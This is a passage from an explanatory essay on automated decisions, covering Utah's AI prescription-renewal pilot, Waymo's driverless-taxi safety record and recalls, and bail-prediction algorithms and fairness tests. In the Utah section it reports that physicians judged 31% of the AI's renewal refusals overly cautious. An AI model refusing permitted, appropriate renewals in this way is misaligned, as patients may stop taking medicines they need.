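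### What counts as right when physicians disagree

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

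Out of every 1,000 requests, 720 get a recommendation to renew. The first physician accepts about 655 of these and questions 65. The second physician accepts 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither would approve on the information available.

The 97% figure depends heavily on how the state counts approvals. If two physicians each objected to a random 9% of renewals, at least one would approve 99% of cases, but both would approve only 83%. The counting rule alone could therefore change the AI's score by 16 points. In the pilot, a second opinion could only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the 655 renewals that the first physician had accepted. Any bad renewal that the first physician missed counted as a success.

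The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, which no physician could meet. But if physicians renew prescriptions too readily, an AI that agrees with them will too. The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if the chatbot failed to ask about a new symptom, they might never learn of it. The readers in Wisconsin avoided this problem because they worked from separate, better photographs.

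Physicians also reviewed cases that the AI had declined to renew on clinical grounds. They agreed with 69% of these refusals and called the other 31% overly cautious. In its slides, the state describes overcaution as good. That is reasonable while the system is new, although a patient who gives up after a refusal may stop taking a drug they need. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The 91% figure would then no longer apply, because physicians had been checking the system as it was before the change. IDx-DR's developers could not change their system during its trial.

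A better test would compare hospital visits, side effects and missed doses among people who used the AI and similar people who renewed in the usual way. The state plans to measure some of these outcomes. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside team had found weaknesses that someone might exploit by deliberately misusing the system. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

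### The medical licensing board's objection

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that decision, they said, patients may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

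The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. It also invited the board to examine the results as they came in. This is a good answer about the first stage, but the board's argument is strongest for the later stages, when renewals would reach the pharmacy before any physician saw them.

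The two sides also disagree about what a renewal is for. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Stanford health law professor Mello argues that the pilot deserves serious analysis because many patients struggle to see a physician and many long-term prescriptions change little. But Mello also points out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up. A man who comes in about his blood pressure tablets might leave with a referral for a suspicious mole. The AI may do well at keeping him on a suitable tablet, but if a renewal is also meant to get him seen once a year, renewing online works against that, and measuring agreement on individual renewals would not reveal the loss. The contract limits how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician, which preserves part of this second purpose.

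Delay can also harm patients. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting the prescription, including its price. An AI that renews prescriptions at any hour can help with only some of these difficulties.

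Responsibility for mistakes is also unsettled. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the state proposed deleting the clause. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts had not yet decided whether such a company has the same responsibility as a physician who signs a prescription.

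At a Utah Medical Board meeting in June (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026), board member James Sutton complained that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this". A week later the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The board and the state's AI office have since set up a joint working group.

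## Driverless taxis and rare situations on the road

Nobody could approve every movement of a steering wheel the way a doctor can approve a prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis without drivers and reports that they had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. A car can encounter things on the street that nobody listed in advance, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

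### How Waymo narrows the task

Waymo reduces surprises by restricting where and when its cars drive. Its cars are Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 car does all the driving without human help, but only in a restricted area or under set conditions, and must be able to come to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, but none exists yet.

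In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the area the cars may serve, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). Road type also limits service. Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas but had offered freeway rides in only some of them, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo can tighten these limits within a day. On 20 April 2026, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water, slowed down and kept going. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, records that the company used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This made the cars less likely to encounter a flood but did not improve how they handled one.

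Simulation lets driving software practice situations that are rare on real roads. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. A Go program's simulator is exact, but the accuracy of a simulated street depends on its model of how people behave. Somebody also has to think of a situation before it can be simulated.

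When a car encounters something confusing, it can also send a question to Waymo's remote staff, who provide information or advice while the software keeps driving. Nobody approves the vast majority of the car's decisions, so this is still full automation, with occasional human advice. Stopping is a weaker fallback on the road than refusing to grade a photograph is in an eye clinic, because a stopped car may block other road users.

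### What the objective leaves unwritten

"Take the passenger there safely and legally" is an incomplete goal for a driverless taxi because its parts can conflict. If a delivery van blocks a narrow street and the only way past it crosses a solid centre line, a car that never crosses the line could wait for half an hour. Most people would check for oncoming traffic and go round. Similarly, when an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light, the car may be able to make room only by edging over the stop line. The law settles some of these conflicts, but a programmer still has to decide how much delay or danger justifies breaking each rule.

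Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. Staying out of a bus's way is sensible when it is trying to pull out, but dangerous when it has stopped to let children cross the road. In 2025, the software failed to distinguish between these situations.

### The safety record and how researchers measure it

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study from Waymo's own safety research, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Its rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists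 and motorcyclists were also lower by statistically significant amounts, and its rate was not significantly higher for any crash type.

The human benchmark is a crash rate calculated from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive. Kusano and colleagues matched it to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo also adjusts it for where in a city its taxis drive. Suppose people crash twice per million miles in the centre and once per million in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 1.3 crashes per million miles. For a taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre, the benchmark should be 1.8. If the fleet crashes 1.5 times per million miles, it does worse than the city's average driver but better than people do on the same mix of streets.

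Researchers also have to count crashes in the same units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed car per 100 miles. Waymo's records cover only its own cars, so they should be compared with the second figure. Comparing them with the first would make Waymo look twice as bad as it is.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that the police never hear about, which by a federal estimate are 32% of injury crashes. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 3.77, which is 82% fewer. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmark for crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where it reports 95% fewer. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count that small could be partly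 luck, but even if Waymo's long-run average would have produced nine, the reduction would still be about 84%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made its own estimate in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps during those years, so the researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have taken to the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' automated cars. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the crashes they kept, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

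| Source | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Waymo's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% lower |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% lower |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Any that people would report to police | 68% lower |

The headline figures of 95% and 68% differ mostly because they cover different crashes. For injuries of any kind, the company and the insurers' institute report nearly the same figure, even though they studied different periods and used different methods. This makes the result hard to dismiss as company marketing.

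But the average human driver is a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Waymo has also driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. The published comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo had driven little on freeways.

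### Stopped school buses

Drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do, and rolled it out broadly across its fleet in mid-September. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a car with this software would stop or slow for a school bus, calculate that it might be blocking the bus, and drive on before the stop arm went back in.

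The instruction to keep out of a bus's way was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before, but the new predictions triggered it in the wrong situation. Waymo changed the car's priorities so that it now gives priority to staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way. The error therefore involved both conditions for full automation, because the car misread the situation and had its goals in the wrong order for it.

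NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened a federal investigation on 17 October. It cites a media report of a car in Atlanta that stopped, then drove round the front of a bus near children who were getting off. Waymo updated the software in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. NPR (2025) reported that in one Austin case, a Waymo car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

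Referring a doubtful case to a person can also fail. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car correctly treated the scene as doubtful and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles, none of which NTSB identifies as driverless, also passed the bus while it was stopped. A machine that learned only by copying drivers could therefore learn to pass stopped school buses.

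On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. According to the summary of the filing in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Every affected car had the new software by then, so a slow rollout can't explain them. They might have the same cause as before or a different one, such as the mistaken answer in January. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet concluded that the remedy failed.

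Press reports give different numbers of incidents because they count different things. The recall filing lists 12 traffic citations that Waymo linked to the software fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents that the Austin district had documented, whether or not they were linked to that fault. The 2026 query lists eight citations from Austin, but the total is confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how often the cars pass school buses.

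### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving, released software meant to correct both faults, and resumed freeway trips from 25 June.

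The problem came back in the autumn. Citing the recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In the DMV's main example, three cars entered a closure on Route 101. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, so these entries were probably among the first eight incidents. Another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

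California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere else.

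On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. The recall for closed lanes had no final remedy yet, so the cars stay off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) links the other to a collision at an intersection, which happened after something temporarily hid the officer whose directions the car was following. A person would assume that the officer was still there and the last signal still applied. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November so that they respond better to signals from police and other emergency staff.

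| Federal action | Date | Vehicles | Incidents described |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus recall | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions |
| Flooded road recall | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 |
| Construction zone recall | 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | 13 |
| School bus query | 6 November 2026 | 2,895 | Total confidential |
| Closed freeway lane recall | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 11, no collisions |
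| Police signal recall | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | A collision |

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put the November recalls at 3,871 vehicles, but that figure is from July. A recall covers every car that runs the faulty software, including thousands that never encountered the situation that prompted it, so these vehicle counts are not counts of failures.

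### How many miles it takes to see a rare error

Suppose the software makes a certain error once every 10 million miles on average. If the errors occur independently, the chance of driving *m* million miles without seeing one is

*P*(none) = e^(−*m*/10)

If an error occurs on average once every 10 million miles, a fleet has a 37% chance of not seeing it in its first 10 million miles. The fleet must drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, a rate at which 30 million miles would take about 15 weeks.

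Waymo's fleet ran the faulty school bus software for about seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles, before the company began replacing it. An error that occurs once in 10 million miles would have had about a 25% chance of never occurring over that distance. The school bus error was easier to find because it happened more often. It led to 12 citations, or about one every 1.2 million miles, and not every error leads to a citation.

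Measuring how often an error happens takes far longer than seeing it once. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, researchers need around 100 cases. For this error, that means a billion miles, or almost ten years at two million miles a week. Checking a repair is also slow. The fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without the error to show with 95% confidence that it now happens less than once in 10 million miles. Another software change could reintroduce the error, as the August release did with school buses, and researchers would have to restart the count.

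Errors also come in clusters, which makes total mileage less informative than the formula implies. The cars run much the same software, so if one mishandles a closed ramp, the next may too. Seven cars entered closed lanes on a single day in May. Sending a hundred cars past the same ramp provides little evidence of how they would handle a different one.

### Why a good average can hide a bad scene

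A low overall crash rate says very little about how the cars behave in one rare kind of scene. Take Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the human benchmark of 3.77. Now suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves a certain unusual scene, that people crash there at their normal rate, and that Waymo's cars crash there 100 times as often as people do. If this danger were added to Waymo's current rate, it would contribute

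377 / 10,000 ≈ 0.04 injury crashes per million miles

The total would rise from 0.67 to 0.71 and the reported reduction would fall from 82% to 81%, a change nobody would notice from the average.

The known failures barely affect even that average. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash, and the freeway incidents happened on roads outside the comparison. The injury figures do include collisions like the one in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA is investigating. But this was a familiar kind of accident, and the cars are best at preventing familiar accidents.

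Waymo's cars can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still mishandle a stopped school bus or a line of cones. Their safety record is strong evidence for using them on the streets where it was recorded, but weak evidence about freeways or a situation that only one car encounters in a year. These failures appeared in ordinary traffic, whereas KataGo's were found by an opponent searching for them.

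Waymo can avoid some of these situations by further limiting where and when its cars drive. Cars that stay off freeways won't encounter closed freeway lanes. Similarly, the Austin school district asked for the cars to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Officers directing traffic are harder to avoid because they may appear at any intersection at any hour.

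## Bail decisions, where the goal is disputed and outcomes are missing

Soon after an arrest, a judge makes a bail decision, which determines what happens to the defendant until the case is over. Guilt and punishment are decided later. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require a deposit of money, or order detention. A judge who orders detention never learns whether that person would have caused any trouble if released, whereas a camera can show that a driverless car mistakenly passed a stopped school bus.

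Programs advise many American judges on bail, but a person still makes the final decision, as *Man and Machine*, a research review, explains (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). The evidence about full automation therefore comes from simulations and comparisons between judges and their software.

### Why bail looks like a prediction problem

Judges make bail decisions millions of times a year, and each one depends on what the defendant would do if released, as Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. In New York, where they did their study, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The goal therefore looks settled, and courts have many records of past defendants.

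Many courts already use a simple risk score. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It separately scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and flags a risk of violence. A formula then turns these into a recommendation.

Such scores are better than guessing, but not by a wide margin. Researchers often measure them by pairing defendants who got into trouble with defendants who didn't and checking how often the one who got into trouble had the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools in which the figure ranged from 64% to 73%.

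### The New York simulation

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The program used decision trees, which sort defendants by a series of questions, such as whether they have missed court before. It built the trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and combined them to estimate each defendant's risk. The researchers then simulated the results of releasing the lowest-risk defendants first.

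The program could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut detention by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, so the first figure doesn't measure the reduction in offenses such as burglary.

Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Even a program trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it copied their general habits without their inconsistency.

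### Outcomes that nobody can observe

These results depend on what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is unknown. Stripe faced the same problem, called selective labels, with blocked payments. For example, suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record, and jails the other 40. If 12 of the 60 miss court, a program trained on those 60 estimates that such people miss court 20% of the time, so it predicts that 20 would miss court if all 100 were released.

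But the judge met these people and may have noticed something that isn't in the file, such as a gang tattoo. If half of the 40 would have missed court, the total is 32. Based on the records alone, the total could be anywhere from 12, if none of the 40 would have missed court, to 52, if all of them would have.

Missing outcomes leave only one kind of disagreement between a person and a program unresolved. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a lender whose staff approve or refuse loans. Repayment records show whether staff were right to approve a loan that a program would have refused, but there are no such records when staff refused a loan that the program would have approved.

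A court can hardly release people it considers dangerous for the sake of better data, as Stripe did with suspicious payments. Kleinberg and colleagues instead used the fact that New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Here is a simplified version of the comparison with invented numbers:

| | Released out of 100 | Missed court |
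|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the ten the program rates riskiest | 80 | 12 |

The program has three fewer missed hearings than the strict judge at the same release rate. Nobody had to guess an outcome, because the lenient judge released everyone in the last row.

This comparison gives no information about the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed. To account for them, the researchers ran the simulation several times, with different assumptions about how much riskier such defendants were than their files suggested. The 41.9% figure probably depends more on these assumptions, because jailing fewer people means releasing some whom judges had detained.

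Missing outcomes can greatly affect comparisons between judges and algorithms. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined what share of judges in another city did worse than an algorithm. When they assumed only that jailed defendants might all have behaved well if released, or might all have misbehaved, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. They needed the random assignment of judges to get a useful estimate.

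### Which harms should count

Even a court that cares only about misconduct has to decide how bad each kind is, and more data won't settle that. Suppose one release policy leads to 150 missed hearings and 10 violent crimes, while another leads to 120 missed hearings and 14 violent crimes. If a violent crime counts as much as 5 missed hearings, the second policy is better, because its total harm equals 190 missed hearings rather than 200. If a violent crime counts as much as 10, the first is better, with a total of 250 rather than 260.

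Detention also does harm. A man who spends three weeks in jail may lose his job and be unable to care for his children. A judge who releases him despite a high risk score may have misjudged the risk, or may have thought the hardship mattered more. Another judge may worry about jailing too many people from one racial group. Economists call these unrecorded considerations omitted payoffs. Because of them, a program's decisions can lead to fewer missed hearings than judges' decisions and still be worse when all the judges' goals are counted.

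Kleinberg and colleagues found that the gains remained when they tested whether concern for defendants' jobs or marriages could explain them. Rambachan (2024), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Automating the decisions in which those mistakes occurred was an improvement, but the effect of automating every decision depended on the preferences assumed. This supports automating some bail decisions more than automating all of them.

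Judges may also have motives that the law doesn't recognise. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges up for re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Automating the decision may not remove this motive, because the officials who choose the program's cut-off may also stand for election.

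### Why two fairness tests can conflict

Fairness between groups could be part of the objective, but people would first have to agree on how to measure it. One test, predictive parity, requires a "high risk" label to mean the same thing for everyone, so that people with the label go on to offend at the same rate in each group. Another, equalised odds, requires the program to make mistakes at the same rates in each group. Both sound reasonable. Here is a program that passes the first test and fails the second:

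| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would offend if released | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Share of those labelled who would offend | 35 of 50 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Share of harmless people labelled high risk | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get the label as a harmless person in group B. The program could equalise the two rates at 30% by labelling 24 harmless people in group B instead of 6. But then only 14 of the 38 labelled people in that group, or 37%, would offend, so the label would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

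The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let *b* be the share of a group that would offend, *t* the share of those offenders whom the program labels, and *q* the share of labelled people who would offend. Then

share of harmless people labelled = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *q*)/*q* × *t*

If *q* and *t* are the same in both groups but *b* differs, the result must differ too, unless the program never labels a harmless person. A better algorithm can shrink the gap, but someone has to choose which test matters more.

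The offending rates may be misleading because courts usually count rearrests, which depend partly on where the police spend their time. Two neighbourhoods with the same amount of crime can have very different arrest rates. Missed hearings are a more reliable measure because the court records them itself.

Leaving race out of the data doesn't resolve the dispute over fairness either. Age predicts misconduct, and Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, so a program that uses age can still rate them as riskier on average. Leaving out gender can harm women, because the program then tends to overestimate their risk. In the simulation, the New York program reduced both crime and racial disparities, so an algorithm can improve on judges by more than one measure, though it still couldn't satisfy every definition of fairness.

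### The case against predicting what individuals will do

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them. They argue that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids seven common flaws. Applied to bail, the flaws look like this:

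- **Predicting is different from helping.** A high risk of missing court doesn't show whether a defendant needs jail or a reminder by text message.
- **The measured outcome isn't the one that matters.** A rearrest is only a proxy for a crime.
- **The training data don't match the people judged.** Released defendants may differ from jailed ones.
- **Some outcomes are hard to predict.** A defendant may miss court because a bus broke down.
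- **Error rates differ between groups.** Adjusting the algorithm doesn't remove the social causes.
- **People need a way to contest decisions.** Providing one uses up some of the savings from automation.
- **People adapt to the measure.** Prosecutors might add charges if they know that charges raise the score.

In the version published in 2024, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that these problems make predictive optimisation fail "on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its sellers promise. That version draws on a review of 387 reports, articles and other items.

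Human judges have many of the same flaws. They can't see the future or observe what jailed defendants would have done, and they often ignore most of the information they have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which a two-factor rule best fit the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. If the New York results are even roughly right, rejecting a program for its poor predictions would mean relying on judges, whose predictions are worse.

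The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues against comparing automated systems with a single fallible person, because institutions guard against human mistakes in important decisions with procedures such as giving reasons and allowing challenges. Automation can remove these protections. The chapter mentions a system for deciding who should get a publicly funded carer, in which an assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems because that person was an amputee.

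This answer is convincing about the right to challenge a decision, but less so about accuracy. A defendant can tell a judge that he missed his last hearing because he was in hospital, while a program that only counts missed hearings will count that absence against him. But a court could let defendants appeal against a program's decision, and would then have to weigh the cost of those appeals against the benefit of better predictions.

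### Judges who override the algorithm

Bail has plentiful data but requires difficult judgment, which puts it in the cell of Goldfarb and Lindsay's table where people and machines should work together. Angelova and colleagues tested how well this works in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges see a risk score and a recommendation but can override both. The city's score simply adds up points for things like age, pending charges and past convictions. It predicted misconduct about as well as a more complex program like the one in New York.

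A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one because the lenient judge releases more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who was more lenient than the algorithm but agreed with its ranking would have the same amount of misconduct as the algorithm in this comparison.

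On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random whom to override. Angelova and colleagues conclude that automating release decisions could substantially reduce misconduct. This is the strongest evidence for full automation of bail, though the comparison is based on the legal goal of minimising misconduct at a given release rate.

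The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They used the information in the score much as their colleagues did, but made better use of information it left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling, which isn't an option for a program that only sorts people into "release" and "detain". After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges overreacted by jailing more low-risk people.

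A court could therefore do better than full automation if it let only the best judges override the score. It would first have to identify those judges, and their age, politics and experience are little help. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which was the only clear difference in background.

### The randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result for the algorithm. The researchers randomly chose which cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, came with the PSA's scores and recommendation. The judge then set either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

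Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to 75%, but didn't significantly change how often the judge was wrong. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect.

The researchers then asked how the PSA would have done by itself, although no defendant's fate ever depended on it alone. These are the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see its recommendation:

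| | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge sets signature bond** | 510 | 195 |
| **Judge sets cash bail** | 89 | 149 |

In 195 cases, the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge didn't require it, so the court knows how those defendants behaved without it. Suppose 140 of them stayed out of trouble. Following the PSA would have meant requiring cash from all 140 unnecessarily. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash and the PSA recommended against it, so nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved without it. Even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, following the PSA would have led to 51 more unnecessary cash requirements than the judge's decisions did, and the difference would be larger if some of them wouldn't have.

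The real analysis, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, is more elaborate but works on the same principle. They found that following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. They also varied how much a needless demand for cash counted, from a hundredth as much as a wrongful release to a hundred times as much, and could not show that the PSA was better at any point in that range. For missed hearings, the judge was clearly better once a needless demand counted at least 1.63 times as much as a wrongful release. Below that, the results were inconclusive.

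They also gave the facts behind the PSA's score to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge. Much stronger models now exist, so this is weak evidence of how a current one would do.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement may come from the cut-off. In the Wisconsin table, the PSA recommends cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in 25%. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail needlessly in many cases if its cut-off is too strict. Angelova and colleagues matched release rates, so they measured only the ranking. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as the county would have used it. A court thinking of automating bail needs both a good ranking and a cut-off that reflects how the court weighs the possible harms.

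The tools and the people differed too. The mid-Atlantic city had built its score from data on its own defendants and updated it several times. The Wisconsin trial compared one judge's decisions with and without the PSA, and that judge may have resembled the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm elsewhere. The decisions also differed, since some defendants given cash bail pay it and go home.

Advice can also influence judges without improving their predictions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that this happened even though the risk predictions hadn't changed. This may be because a judge who releases someone on a program's advice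 has less to fear if the person commits a crime.

In a 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite an earlier analysis that combined 22 studies and found small falls in both imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, where judges receive risk scores at sentencing, the influence of the recommendations declined over time.

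## Robodebt, where a clear rule was applied to the wrong data

Two people who apply Australia's Social Security Act 1991 to the same payslips should arrive at the same welfare payment, whereas judges disagree about which harms matter in a bail decision. The amount of an unemployment or student benefit depends on what the person earned in each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid. It wrongly claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of people because it used their annual income.

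### How a year's income became a debt

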